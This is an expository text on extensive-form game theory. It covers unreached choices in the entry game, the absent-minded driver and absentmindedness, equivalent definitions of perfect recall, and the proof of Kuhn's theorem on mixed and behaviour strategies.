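No tree has this as its unreduced table. In such a tree, player 1 would have three strategies, and since 3 is prime, she could have only one information set with a real choice. Player 2, with two strategies, could also have only one. The player who made the first real choice would therefore reach a different node with each strategy, and so a different play. But two of player 1's rows share the play that ends on turn 2, and player 2's two columns share the play that ends on turn 1, so neither player could have made the first real choice.

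Coalescing fails here because player 2's turn comes between player 1's two turns. No one can rebuild the tree from the reduced table without also knowing which strategies were merged.

### Why unreached choices matter

Game theorists specify even the choices that have no effect on the play, and a standard example, the entry game, shows why. An incumbent has the only shop in town, and an entrant decides whether to open a second one. If the entrant stays out, she gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If she enters, he can fight her with a price war, which gives each of them −1, or accommodate her, which gives each of them 1.

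| Grand strategy | Payoffs (entrant, incumbent) | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| {out, fight} | 0, 2 | Yes |
| {out, accommodate} | 0, 2 | No, she gains by coming in |
| {in, fight} | −1, −1 | No, either gains by switching |
| {in, accommodate} | 1, 1 | Yes |

The grand strategies {out, fight} and {out, accommodate} lead to the same play because the incumbent never acts if the entrant stays out. But only {out, fight} is a Nash equilibrium. The incumbent's choice determines what the entrant would get if she came in, and therefore whether staying out is her best option. So we can't tell from the play alone whether the players are in equilibrium.

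The equilibrium {out, fight} has the same weakness as {b, g, f} in the homework game, because a price war would give the incumbent 2 less than accommodating the entrant. An entrant who knows the incumbent's payoffs should expect him to accommodate, so she should enter. We can only make this criticism because the incumbent's grand strategy includes his choice after entry, even though the entrant stays out.

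Self-confirming equilibrium is a weaker notion that only requires players to hold beliefs that nothing they observe contradicts. *Sequential Games* applies it to a version of the entry game in which the incumbent gets 0 from a price war instead of −1. The entrant stays out if she thinks a fight is at least as likely as not, and because she stays out, she never discovers that he would have accommodated her. In this sense {out, accommodate} is stable. Her belief about what he would do differs from his actual strategy, whereas in a Nash equilibrium "fight" describes both.

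### Choices that a player's own plan rules out

The incumbent can't prevent entry, so any sensible plan has to cover it. It is harder to see why a strategy should cover situations that the player's own earlier choices rule out.

Suppose we extend the entry game so that, once a price war starts, the entrant can hold on or close her shop. If she holds on, both get −1 as before. If she closes, she gets −1/2 and the incumbent, who has the town to himself again, gets 3/2. Her strategies {out, hold on} and {out, close} are equivalent because she never opens a shop under either, but a strategy must still include one of the two choices.

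Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, objected that game theorists call a strategy a plan of action but don't use it as one. A person who has decided not to open a shop has no reason to plan for a price war. A plan in the everyday sense is closer to a reduced strategy, which specifies how she will respond to what other people might do but leaves out situations that her own choices rule out.

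Reduced strategies are enough for Nash equilibrium. If we replace a strategy in a Nash equilibrium with an equivalent one, every payoff comparison in the definition has the same result, so the new combination is also a Nash equilibrium. For example, both {out, hold on, fight} and {out, close, fight} are equilibria of the extended game.

These grand strategies differ in whether the incumbent's readiness to fight makes sense. If the entrant would hold on in the price war, fighting gives him −1 and accommodating gives him 1, so his threat to fight isn't credible. If she would close, fighting gives him 3/2, so his threat is credible and she is right to stay out. Her choice in the price war matters because he has to predict it to decide whether to fight, and she has to predict his decision to choose between in and out.

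Rubinstein proposed reading an equilibrium strategy as a plan together with the considerations that make the plan optimal. On this reading, "close" represents the incumbent's belief about what the entrant would do if she came in and he fought, not something she intends to do. If she planned to come in, his belief could match her plan. Because she plans to stay out, her plan doesn't cover what she would do after entering, so her strategy has to specify his belief separately.

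This reading has some awkward consequences. We can no longer say that a player chooses her strategy, because she doesn't choose what other people believe. With three or more players, a single entry in her strategy has to represent what all the others think she would do, so the model tacitly assumes that they agree. A theorist who studies only simple strategies is now also making an assumption about everyone's beliefs. Perhaps most troubling, if the entrant does come in, the incumbent has just seen her depart from her strategy, yet in the theory he still expects her to follow the rest of it.

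The textbook *Sequential Games* offers another defense of complete strategies by pointing out that one person's planning can produce them. Ann can stay out and get a safe 2, or go in and play a game with Bob in which each picks B or S without seeing the other's choice. She gets 3 if both pick B, 1 if both pick S, and nothing otherwise. Suppose she thinks Bob is equally likely to pick either. She folds back, which means she starts at the end and works backwards. Once in, B would be worth 3/2 to her and S only 1/2, so she would pick B. Going in is therefore worth 3/2, which is less than 2, so she stays out. Her reasoning has produced the complete strategy {out, B}. If she thought Bob had only a one-in-ten chance of picking B, the same steps would give {out, S}.

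According to the textbook, she could also plan forwards. She would compare 2 for staying out, 3/2 for going in and picking B, and 1/2 for going in and picking S, and choose the largest. This gives her only "out", which is a reduced strategy. The textbook treats both ways of planning as reasonable, so it does not call reduced strategies "plans of action".

Folding back could supply the extra choice, but Ann doesn't need it once she has decided to stay out. The incumbent in the extended entry game needs it more, because we can't say whether he should fight without some prediction of what the entrant would do in a price war.

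Bonanno's *Rational play in games* aims only to describe how rational players actually behave, so its models can leave out choices at decision points that are not reached. They represent each possible state of affairs by a play instead of a strategy profile, and they specify players' beliefs only at decision points that the play reaches, just before the player chooses. If the entrant stays out, the model includes what she believed when she decided, but not what the incumbent would have done.

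## Plays that no grand strategy reaches

Each of the five plays in the homework game comes from at least one grand strategy, but in a game with absentmindedness some plays may come from none.

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) coined the term "absentmindedness" for a player's inability to tell apart two nodes on the same path. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) defines the degree of absentmindedness of an information set as the largest number of its nodes that lie on a single play.

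Absentmindedness is an extreme kind of forgetting, and perfect recall rules it out. Someone who has forgotten what she chose this morning but knows she is now making her evening decision is forgetful without being absentminded.

### When every play has a grand strategy

Suppose that no play passes through the same information set twice, and let Z be any play. To build a grand strategy that leads to Z, we first collect the choices q(t) for all nodes t in Z after the root. Because Z passes through each information set at most once, we collect at most one choice from each set. We then add any one feasible choice from each information set that Z does not pass through.

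The resulting set S contains exactly one choice from every information set, so S is a grand strategy. S contains every choice along Z, and only one play has all its choices in S, so ζ(S) = Z.

For the play {0, 1, 2} in the homework game, we collect a and g. The play misses the teacher's information set, so we add either e or f.

Suppose instead that some play passes through an information set H at a node t and again at a later node t′, and that H has at least two feasible choices. Let c be the choice that the play takes at t. We follow the play to t′, take a different feasible choice c′ there, and continue in any way until the game ends, or forever if it doesn't. The new play takes both c and c′ from H. No grand strategy contains both, so no grand strategy leads to this play.

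Together, the two arguments show that ζ reaches every play if and only if no play passes more than once through an information set with at least two choices. Returning to a set with only one choice doesn't prevent ζ from reaching a play, because the play must take the same choice each time. Piccione and Rubinstein require at least two options at every decision node, so in their model absentmindedness always leaves some play that ζ does not reach.

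### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, a man in a bar is planning his drive home. The second highway exit leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he takes neither, he ends up at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

```
first junction (driver)
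├─ exit → disastrous area (0)
└─ continue → second junction (driver)
              ├─ exit → home (4)
              └─ continue → motel (1)
```

The driver is the only player, and both junctions belong to his one information set. So he has two grand strategies, {exit} and {continue}, but the tree has three plays.

| Play | Where he ends up | Payoff | Grand strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| exit | Disastrous area | 0 | {exit} |
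| continue, exit | Home | 4 | None |
| continue, continue | Motel | 1 | {continue} |

The third play also passes through the information set twice, but the driver makes the same choice both times, so {continue} leads to it. To get home, he would have to continue at the first junction and exit at the second. If the highway had 17 identical junctions, there would be 18 plays but still only two grand strategies. He could plan to take the first exit or to take none, and no grand strategy would lead to the other 16 plays.

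Without randomising, he does best by continuing, for a payoff of 1. A mixed strategy doesn't help, because if he tosses a coin in the bar and follows {continue} with probability m and {exit} otherwise, he still never gets home, and his expected payoff is m, which is at most 1.

A behaviour strategy does help, because he tosses the coin again at each junction. Suppose he continues with probability p each time. He then reaches the disastrous area with probability 1 − p, home with probability p(1 − p), and the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is

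4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this expression is 4 − 6p, so the expected payoff peaks at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. With a fair coin he would get home more often (1/4 of the time instead of 2/9), but he would also take the first exit more often (1/2 instead of 1/3), and his expected payoff would fall to 5/4.

Any behaviour strategy with p strictly between 0 and 1 gives a positive probability to the play that leads home. Every mixed strategy gives that play probability zero, because a mixed strategy only randomizes over the two grand strategies and neither leads home. So none of these behaviour strategies has an equivalent mixed strategy. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger cite Ritzberger's 2001 theorem that in finite games this can happen only with absentmindedness.

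The calculation depends on the driver drawing a new action each time he reaches the information set. If "a distribution at each information set" meant one draw per set, kept for the whole trip, he would have only his mixed strategies. The two readings are equivalent in a game without absentmindedness, because no play passes through the same information set twice.

Piccione and Rubinstein also give a general result about when randomising can help, which they credit to John Isbell in 1957. It covers finite problems with one decision maker, possibly facing chance. If there is no absentmindedness, then for any behaviour strategy, some plan that doesn't randomise is at least as good. The probabilities at an information set enter the probability of each play at most once, so the expected payoff is a weighted average of what the choices there would yield, and the player loses nothing by putting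 all the weight on the best one. She can repeat this at each information set until no randomness is left.

For the driver, p enters twice, which gives the p² term, and the best value of p can lie strictly between 0 and 1. In any tree with absentmindedness, there are payoffs for which randomising does better than every plan without it. If a play that no grand strategy reaches has a payoff of 1 and all other plays have a payoff of 0, every plan without randomising earns 0, while a behaviour strategy that gives every choice positive probability earns more.

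### Changing the plan at a junction

The example became famous for a puzzle about what the driver should think once he is on the road. Suppose he has decided to continue with probability 2/3. Over many such trips he would arrive at the first junction every time and at the second two-thirds of the time, so 3/5 of his arrivals would be at the first. If he could now pick a new p for the rest of the trip, his expected payoff would be

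(3/5)[4p(1 − p) + p²] + (2/5)[4(1 − p) + p].

This peaks at p = 1/3, where it is 9/5, compared with 8/5 if he keeps to 2/3. So he seems to have a reason to drop the plan he made in the bar, although his preferences haven't changed and he knew he would reach a junction.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) replied that there is no inconsistency. At a junction the driver controls only what he does there, whereas the calculation above lets him change his behaviour at both. Suppose he takes it as given that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other junction. Exiting now is worth (2/5) × 4 = 8/5. Continuing is worth (3/5) × (4/3 + 2/3) + (2/5) × 1, which is also 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) answered that this assumption about what he controls is plausible, but not the only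 possible one. They also think the puzzle is strongest when he has no coin, and the reply doesn't remove it in that case. If he plans to continue, he is equally likely to be at either junction, so exiting this once would be worth 2 on average and continuing would be worth 1.

### Formalisms that leave the driver out

Kuhn and Selten ruled out absentmindedness in their definitions of a game. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger don't need to, because their formalism can't represent the driver's problem.

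In this framework a choice, like a node, is a set of plays. It contains the plays that remain possible once the player has made that choice. If we label the plays of the homework game by their terminal nodes, the teacher's choice to excuse the student is {5, 7} and her choice to fail the student is {6, 8}. Two different choices at the same information set cannot overlap.

The driver's choices overlap, which the rule forbids, because the play home belongs to both. "Exit" must contain the play to the disastrous area, which results from exiting at the first junction, and the play home, which results from exiting at the second. "Continue" must contain the play home and the play to the motel, because both are still possible after he passes the first junction.

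Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger defend the restriction by asking why a player should regard a play as possible if she can prevent it. As it stands, this argument excludes too many plays. The student in the homework game can prevent every play that begins with b by choosing a, but we still want to call those plays possible. The driver's situation is odder, because every plan he can make without randomising prevents the play home, yet that play can occur if he tosses a coin.

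Another notation for games also excludes the driver, for a simpler reason. Streufert compares two notations that identify a node with the choices leading to it, one recording them as a sequence and the other as a set.

| Node | As a sequence | As a set |
|---|---|---|
| First junction | | { } |
| Disastrous area | (exit) | {exit} |
| Second junction | (continue) | {continue} |
| Home | (continue, exit) | {continue, exit} |
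| Motel | (continue, continue) | {continue} |

A set can't contain the same choice twice, so the second junction and the motel become the same node. Streufert proves that, apart from the names of nodes and choices, we can write every game in his general framework with sequences, and exactly those without absentmindedness with sets.

The recent paper *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) excludes this case by considering only "timeable" games, which roughly means that players always know how many actions have come before. Such players can distinguish any two nodes on the same path by counting, whereas the driver cannot because he is unable to count junctions.

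Other notations can represent absentmindedness if they are extended. An influence diagram replaces the game tree with a graph of the dependencies between decisions and chance events, and it normally has one node for each information set. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) keeps that node for the player's rule and adds a chance node for the outcome of each visit. The driver would have one decision node, where he sets p, and two chance nodes, one for each junction.

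### A fact about choice or a limit of the notation

Several formalisms can't express the driver's problem, so we might suspect that it is just badly modeled. Itzhak Gilboa took this view in 1997. As Piccione and Rubinstein report, he held that we can and should write every decision problem so that no information set contains two nodes of the same path.

Gilboa replaces the driver with two agents who share his payoffs. Chance decides which agent acts at the first junction, with equal probabilities, and neither agent knows which junction is his. Each agent has his own information set, and no play passes through either set twice. The tree has six plays, and each results from some grand strategy. In the only equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each continues with probability 2/3, as in the driver's best plan.

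Gilboa's version also has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Half the time, the agent who continues comes first and they get home. Otherwise, they end up in the disastrous area. The average payoff is 2, more than the 4/3 the driver can achieve. He can't copy this arrangement because he can't give himself different instructions for two junctions that look alike. Gilboa's version makes the play home reachable by adding plans the driver doesn't have, so it describes a different problem.

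*On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) suggests separating the phenomenon, such as the story of the driver, from its formal model. This separation seems right to me, if we leave the driver's psychology aside, because a person who must respond the same way at every junction can't get home by a fixed plan, whichever notation we use.

 Whether anyone is ever in that position is a separate question, and it is about the world rather than the notation.

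The driver needn't have a bad memory to be in this position. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that he might remember every junction perfectly and still be unable to work out that this one is the 17th. Isbell thought of the decision maker as an organisation that sends the same simple instructions to agents who act at different times. If the organisation can't tell its agents apart, or can't give them separate instructions, then, as with the driver, there are plays that none of its plans can reach.

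Piccione and Rubinstein wrote in 1997 that only a model that clearly explains some economic phenomenon could prove the relevance of imperfect recall to economics. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) offers a candidate. With perfect recall, its bargaining game has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the proposer makes the offer he likes best and the respondent accepts at once. With absentmindedness, that outcome is still an equilibrium, but in another the players randomise, agreement can come late, and the respondent has some bargaining power.

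## What perfect recall requires

A player who is not absentminded can still forget what she did earlier. Suppose a woman hides a key in the attic (a) or the basement (b). A year later she has forgotten where it is and has time to search only one place, so she goes up to the attic (c) or down to the basement (d).

```
0 (hides the key)
├─ a → 1 (searches)
│      ├─ c → play ac
│      └─ d → play ad
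└─ b → 2 (searches)
       ├─ c → play bc
       └─ d → play bd
```

Her information sets are {0} and {1, 2}. No play passes through either set twice, because she always knows whether she is hiding the key or looking for it. But when she searches, she doesn't know what she chose at node 0, so she lacks perfect recall.

A player can also forget something she saw. In the coin game, chance tosses a coin, and the player sees how it lands. She can then leave, which ends the game, or stay. If she stays, she later has to guess how the coin landed, and by then she has forgotten.

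```
coin (chance)
├─ heads → sees heads
│          ├─ leave → play 1
│          └─ stay → guesses
│                    ├─ heads → play 2
│                    └─ tails → play 3
└─ tails → sees tails
           ├─ leave → play 4
           └─ stay → guesses
                     ├─ heads → play 5
                     └─ tails → play 6
```

The two nodes at which she guesses form one information set. The two at which she sees the coin are in separate sets, because she can tell them apart then.

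Perfect recall is weaker than perfect information, where every information set has one node. It only requires a player to remember what she knew and chose at her own earlier information sets. As *Imperfect-Recall Games* points out, she may still be unable to observe what chance or another player did. The teacher in the homework game doesn't know whether the student or the goat is to blame, but she has nothing to forget because she hasn't moved before.

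| Game | Perfect information | Perfect recall | No absentmindedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry game | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Homework game | No | Yes | Yes |
| Key game | No | No | Yes |
| Coin game | No | No | Yes |
| Absent-minded driver | No | No | No |

Perfect information implies perfect recall, which in turn rules out absentmindedness. The table shows that neither implication works in reverse.

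Kuhn introduced perfect recall in 1953. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger quote his explanation that it concerns what a player is "allowed by the rules of the game to remember". It is therefore a property of the information sets, not of a player's actual memory. If the rules let the woman keep a note of where she put the key, nodes 1 and 2 belong in separate information sets, and the game has perfect recall.

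The condition also covers only what a player knew when she had a choice to make. If we remove the coin game's option to leave, the player just watches the toss and guesses later. She then has no information set at which she knew the result, so the game formally has perfect recall, even if we still describe her as having seen the coin and forgotten it.

### Three definitions

Kuhn's definition uses the nodes that a strategy allows, meaning those that play can reach while the player follows it. Player i has perfect recall if, for every strategy S_i and every information set H that belongs to i,

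S_i allows some node in H ⇒ S_i allows every node in H.

In the key game, the strategy {a, c} allows node 1 but not node 2, so the condition fails. If the woman remembered her plan to choose a, she could work out that she was at node 1, so her information set should not contain node 2. In the homework game, each of the teacher's strategies allows both of her nodes, because she makes no earlier choice that could rule one out.

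Reinhard Selten's definition of 1975 uses choices instead. Say that a node follows a choice if the path from the root to that node takes the choice, and let P_i(t) be the set of player i's choices that t follows. Selten requires that if one node of an information set follows a given choice of the player, all the others do too. In symbols, for any two nodes t and t′ in the same information set of player i and any choice c in C_i,

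c ∈ P_i(t) ⇒ c ∈ P_i(t′).

Node 1 in the key game follows a and node 2 doesn't, so this condition fails as well. Because we can swap t and t′, the condition is the same as P_i(t) = P_i(t′), which means that the player has made the same choices on the way to every node of the set. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger credit this version to a 2001 book by Perea.

Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook compares whole records of experience. Let E_i(t) be the list, in order, of the information sets that player i has met on the way to t, with the choice she made at each. The requirement is

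E_i(t) = E_i(t′) for any two nodes t and t′ in the same information set of player i.

In the key game, the record is ({0}, a) at node 1 and ({0}, b) at node 2. In the coin game, the record at one guessing node contains the set where she saw heads, and the record at the other contains the set where she saw tails. The coin game also fails the other two tests. The strategy of staying after heads, leaving after tails and guessing heads allows only one of the guessing nodes. By convention, different information sets never share a choice, so "stay after heads" and "stay after tails" are two choices, and each guessing node follows only one of them.

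### Why the definitions agree

Game theorists had used all of these definitions without doing much to show that they were equivalent. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger proved the equivalence in 2017, including for games that never end and games where a player chooses from a continuum. The simpler argument below covers ordinary trees and assumes that every information set has at least two choices and that the other players aren't absentminded.

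Absentmindedness violates all three conditions, so we consider it first. Suppose a path returns to one of player i's information sets. Let H be the first of player i's sets that it returns to, and let t and t′ be its first and second visits to H.

- The record at t′ contains the whole record at t and at least one more entry, so the two records differ. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014) uses this argument.
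- The node t′ follows a choice from H, whereas t follows none, which violates Selten's condition. Streufert gives a similar proof, starting from the earliest node of the set on the path.
- A strategy that leads towards t but makes a different choice at H allows t and not t′, which violates Kuhn's condition.

Now suppose player i isn't absentminded. If the records at t and t′ are equal, they contain the same choices, so Osborne and Rubinstein's condition implies Selten's.

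Conversely, Selten's condition implies that the records at t and t′ contain the same choices. A record also contains information sets and an order, so these must match too. The information sets match because each choice belongs to only one. For the order, suppose that c comes before c′ on the path to t, and let G be the information set where c′ is feasible. The path to t takes c′ at some node in G, and that node follows c. By Selten's condition, every node in G follows c, including the one where the path to t′ takes c′. So c also comes before c′ on the path to t′, and the two records are the same.

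The remaining condition is Kuhn's. A strategy S_i allows t exactly when it contains every choice in P_i(t), since the other players can make the remaining choices on the path to t. So if P_i(t) = P_i(t′), each strategy allows both t and t′ or neither. Foo and Schipper (2025) make the same inference from equal records in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*.

If Selten's condition fails, t follows some choice c that t′ doesn't. Some strategy then contains all of P_i(t′) and makes a choice other than c at the information set where c is feasible. This strategy allows t′ but not t, so Kuhn's condition fails too. This completes the proof that the definitions agree.

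All of them prevent a player from losing information, but they don't prevent her from forming false memories. Ordinary games don't need a separate rule against false memories, because the node that play has reached always belongs to the player's information set. Foo and Schipper study games in which players may be unaware of some possible moves. A player in such a game can reach a point that she can't explain with the moves she knows about, and make up a past that would account for it. Foo and Schipper therefore add a condition against such delusions alongside perfect recall.

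### Choices that nest

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger also found a new way to recognise perfect recall. In their framework, as in the discussion of the driver, a choice is the set of plays that remain possible once the player has made it. A game has perfect recall exactly when, for any two different choices c and c′ of the same player,

c ∩ c′ = ∅, or c ⊂ c′, or c′ ⊂ c.

If a player has perfect recall, any two of the player's choices, written as sets of plays, are either disjoint or one contains the other. The nodes of a tree have the same property when written this way, so the player's choices are also arranged like a tree.

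The modified homework game, where the student also moves at node 1, is a good illustration. With plays labelled by their terminal nodes, her choices are:

```
a = {2, 7, 8}
├─ g = {2}
└─ d = {7, 8}
b = {5, 6}
```

She can hand in her homework (g) or feed it to the goat (d) only after doing it, so both choices lie inside a. The choices have no single root, because a and b are separate, but each choice has only one line of earlier choices above it.

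In the key game, a = {ac, ad} and c = {ac, bc}. The play ac belongs to both, but neither set contains the other. The same thing happens in the coin game, where "stay after heads" is {2, 3} and "guess heads" is {2, 5}.

Perfect recall implies nesting. Suppose some play takes both c and c′, with c first. Then one of the nodes where c′ is feasible follows c. By Selten's condition, all of them do, so every play that takes c′ has already taken c, and therefore c′ ⊂ c.

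For the converse, suppose perfect recall fails without absentmindedness. Then some information set H contains a node t that follows the player's choice c′ and a node t′ that doesn't. Let c be any choice at H. On a play through t, the player can choose both c′ and c, so the two choices overlap. But neither contains the other, because the player can also choose c′ and then something other than c on a play through t, and can choose c but not c′ on a play through t′. Even if the play through t′ later reaches the information set where c′ is feasible, the player has another choice there.

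The rule applies only to choices of the same player. In the original homework game, the student's choice a = {2, 7, 8} and the teacher's choice e = {5, 7} partly overlap, but perfect recall does not require the teacher to remember what the student did. Streufert makes his version of the story violate perfect recall by merging the two into one player, KidTeacher. The tree and the information sets stay the same, but a and e now belong to the same player, who must decide whether to excuse herself without remembering whether she did her homework.

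To check Kuhn's definition, we must first construct a player's strategies from the tree and then look through them. The nesting test needs only the choices, without reference to information sets. Ritzberger (1999) had already shown in *Recall in extensive form games* that choices alone are enough to express perfect recall.

### Remembering actions, remembering knowledge and keeping time in order

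Ritzberger also divided perfect recall into three requirements: players don't forget what they did, they don't forget what they knew, and their information sets have a clear order in time. A game can violate any one of these while meeting the other two.

Say that an information set H comes before H′ if some node of H lies on the path to some node of H′. For a player's own information sets, we can then write the requirements as follows:

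- **What she did.** If two nodes of H′ both come after H, they follow the same choice at H.
- **What she knew.** If H comes before H′, every play that passes through H′ also passes through H.
- **Order.** No information set comes before itself, and if H comes before H′ and H′ before H″, then H comes before H″.

Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, explain the requirement about knowledge in terms of the plays a player can exclude. At H, she can exclude every play that does not pass through H. If she remembers what she knew there, she can still exclude those plays later, at H′.

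The key game violates the first requirement because nodes 1 and 2 follow different choices at node 0. It meets the rest because every play passes through both of the woman's information sets and she always hides the key before she searches.

In the coin game, the player forgets what she knew. When she sees heads, she can exclude plays 4, 5 and 6, but when she guesses, plays 5 and 6 are possible again. She does remember that she stayed, since she couldn't be guessing otherwise.

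This is why the first requirement compares only choices made at the same information set. "Stay after heads" and "stay after tails" have different labels, so a player who remembered the label would also know how the coin landed. If the requirement also compared choices made at different information sets, it would amount to perfect recall by itself, as Perea's version shows.

*A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) makes a similar distinction. It uses the term "A-loss recall" for a player who isn't absentminded and whose records, wherever they differ within an information set, first differ at one of the player's own actions. The woman with the key has A-loss recall, but the player in the coin game doesn't, because her records first differ in what she saw.

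The absent-minded driver violates only the requirement about order, because his one information set comes before itself. He hasn't forgotten a choice as the first requirement defines it, because only the second junction follows another junction, and he can reach it only by continuing at the first.

Together, the requirements imply Selten's condition. Suppose one node of H′ follows a choice c at H, and let t′ be any other node of H′. Because the player remembers what she knew, every play through t′ passes through H. Each such play must reach H before t′, since otherwise H and H′ would either be the same set or each come before the other. In both cases H would come before itself, which is impossible. Because she remembers what she did, t′ also follows c.

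Schlegel and Sun use the division to study forgetting as a deliberate choice. In one of their games, a player sees whether someone else chose A or B. Before making his own choice, he can take a pill that makes him forget what he saw. He remembers taking the pill, but not what he knew earlier, so the game resembles the coin game. Schlegel and Sun have in mind AI agents, which could prove to others that they have deleted information by running on secure hardware.

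Whether a rational player must have perfect recall is less clear. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger write that a game without it doesn't properly capture rational behaviour. But in an earlier working paper, *Perfect Recall* (1997), Ritzberger argued that rationality doesn't imply the requirement about order, and that the information sets must be ordered before we can argue that the rest follows.

An example from Schlegel and Sun supports the earlier, more cautious view. People who send transactions to a blockchain don't control the order in which the network processes them. A user can remember everything she sent and reason perfectly well, yet not know which transaction comes first, and it would be odd to call her irrational for this.

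### Grand strategies without perfect recall

The proof that a grand strategy determines exactly one play does not use perfect recall. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger likewise define their map from strategy profiles to plays before they introduce any condition on memory.

The coin game has four information sets, including chance's, with two choices at each, so there are 16 grand strategies. Each grand strategy leads to one of the six plays. For example, if chance picks heads and the player stays after heads and guesses tails, the result is play 3, whatever she would have done after tails.

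The key game has four grand strategies and four plays, and the outcome map ζ is one-to-one. With perfect recall, the woman would remember where she put the key and have eight grand strategies for the same four plays, so ζ would no longer be one-to-one. The same counts apply to anyone who makes two such decisions in a row and remembers the first.

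## Kuhn's theorem and its proof

By Kuhn's theorem, a player with perfect recall can replace any mixed strategy with a behaviour strategy, or vice versa, without changing the probability of any play. Someone who sees only how the game is played therefore can't tell which kind of strategy the player used. Most of the proof for finite games is keeping track of which strategies lead to which plays.

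In a small example game, the captain of a football team can take a penalty herself (a) or hand it to a teammate (b), which ends the game. If she takes it, the goalkeeper commits to diving left (l) or right (r). She then shoots left (c) or right (d) without knowing which way he will dive.

```
captain
├─ a → goalkeeper
│      ├─ l → captain
│      │      ├─ c → play alc
│      │      └─ d → play ald
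│      └─ r → captain
│             ├─ c → play arc
│             └─ d → play ard
└─ b → play b
```

The two nodes at which she shoots form one information set. She has perfect recall, because at both nodes she has made the same earlier choice, a. Her four strategies are {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}, or ac, ad, bc and bd for short. Suppose she picks one of them at random before the match, with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

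### From weights on strategies to probabilities of plays

If we have a probability distribution over grand strategies, the outcome map ζ turns it into a distribution over plays. Each play gets the total probability of the grand strategies that lead to it:

Pr(Z) = the sum of Pr(S) over all grand strategies S with ζ(S) = Z.

When the players randomise independently, the probability of a grand strategy is the product of the weights that the players give to their own parts of it. If the goalkeeper dives each way half the time, the penalty game looks like this:

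| Grand strategy | Probability | Play |
|---|---|---|
| {a, c, l} | 0.2 | alc |
| {a, c, r} | 0.2 | arc |
| {a, d, l} | 0.05 | ald |
| {a, d, r} | 0.05 | ard |
| {b, c, l} | 0.1 | b |
| {b, c, r} | 0.1 | b |
| {b, d, l} | 0.15 | b |
| {b, d, r} | 0.15 | b |

The last four rows add up to 0.5, the probability that the captain hands over the ball.

We can get the same numbers without listing the grand strategies. A grand strategy leads to Z exactly when it contains every choice on Z, and each player supplies only their own choices. The sum therefore splits into a product with one factor for each player, as Sakos (2025), in *Foundations of Extensive Form Games*, shows. For a player with the mixed strategy σ, the factor is

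σ[Z] = the total weight of the player's strategies that contain all of that player's choices on Z.

On the play alc, the captain's factor is 0.4, since only her strategy ac contains both a and c. The goalkeeper's factor is 1/2. On the play b, the captain's factor is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The goalkeeper makes no choice on that play, so all his strategies are compatible with it and his factor is 1.

A player with a behaviour strategy β also contributes one factor to each play. It is

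β[Z] = the product of the probabilities of the player's choices along Z,

with one term for every time the player moves. Chance contributes a factor of the same kind.

Splitting the probability of a play into a separate weight for each player depends on the players randomising independently. If the captain and the goalkeeper both based their moves on the same coin toss, we couldn't work out the probability of a play from their separate weights.

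### Equivalent randomised strategies

Two strategies of the same player, mixed or behaviour, are equivalent if they give every play the same probability whatever the other players do. This extends the earlier definition for strategies that don't involve randomising.

Two strategies of player i are equivalent exactly when they have the same factor on every play. If the factors agree, so do the probabilities of the plays, because the other players' factors don't depend on i's strategy. For the converse, let everyone else use a behaviour strategy that gives each choice a positive probability. Their factors are then positive on every play, so the probabilities can agree only if i's factors do.

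Foo and Schipper define equivalence by the probability of reaching each node rather than the probability of each play. In a finite game the two definitions agree, because the probability of reaching a node is the sum of the probabilities of the plays through it, and each play ends at a different terminal node.

### The two halves of the theorem

Take any finite game and any player i.

- If player i is not absentminded, every behaviour strategy of player i has an equivalent mixed strategy.
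- If player i has perfect recall, every mixed strategy of player i has an equivalent behaviour strategy.

Many textbooks, including Maschler, Solan and Zamir (2013) in *Behavior strategies and Kuhn's Theorem*, assume perfect recall for both directions. This is convenient because perfect recall rules out absentmindedness, but the assumption is stronger than the first direction needs. The woman who forgets where she hid her key doesn't have perfect recall, yet she can still replace any behaviour strategy with a mixed one.

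Kuhn also proved that the second half fails without perfect recall if every information set offers at least two choices. According to Foo and Schipper, most textbooks leave this part out.

The conditions apply only to the player whose strategy we want to replace. The captain's strategy can be converted no matter how forgetful the goalkeeper is. The goalkeeper can also use either a mixed strategy or a behaviour strategy, and Bonanno's textbook, *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)*, includes a version of the theorem that explicitly allows this for each opponent.

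### From a behaviour strategy to a mixed strategy

Suppose the captain takes the penalty with probability 0.5 and, if she takes it, shoots left with probability 0.8. To build a mixed strategy, we give each of her strategies the product of the probabilities of its choices:

σ(S_i) = the product of β(c) over all choices c in S_i.

This gives ac a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, ad 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, bc 0.4 and bd 0.1.

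The weights add up to 1 because they are the four terms in the expansion of (0.5 + 0.5)(0.8 + 0.2). In general, the product has one bracket for each of the player's information sets. Each bracket is the sum of the probabilities of the choices at that set, so it equals 1, and so does the product.

We now check that σ[Z] = β[Z] for every play Z. Because the player isn't absentminded, Z crosses each of her information sets at most once. A strategy counts towards σ[Z] if it contains the choice Z takes at every set Z crosses. It can contain any choice at the other sets. When we add up the weights of these strategies, each crossed set contributes a factor equal to the probability of the required choice, and each of the other sets contributes the sum of the probabilities of all its choices, which is 1. The total is therefore the product of her probabilities along Z, which is β[Z].

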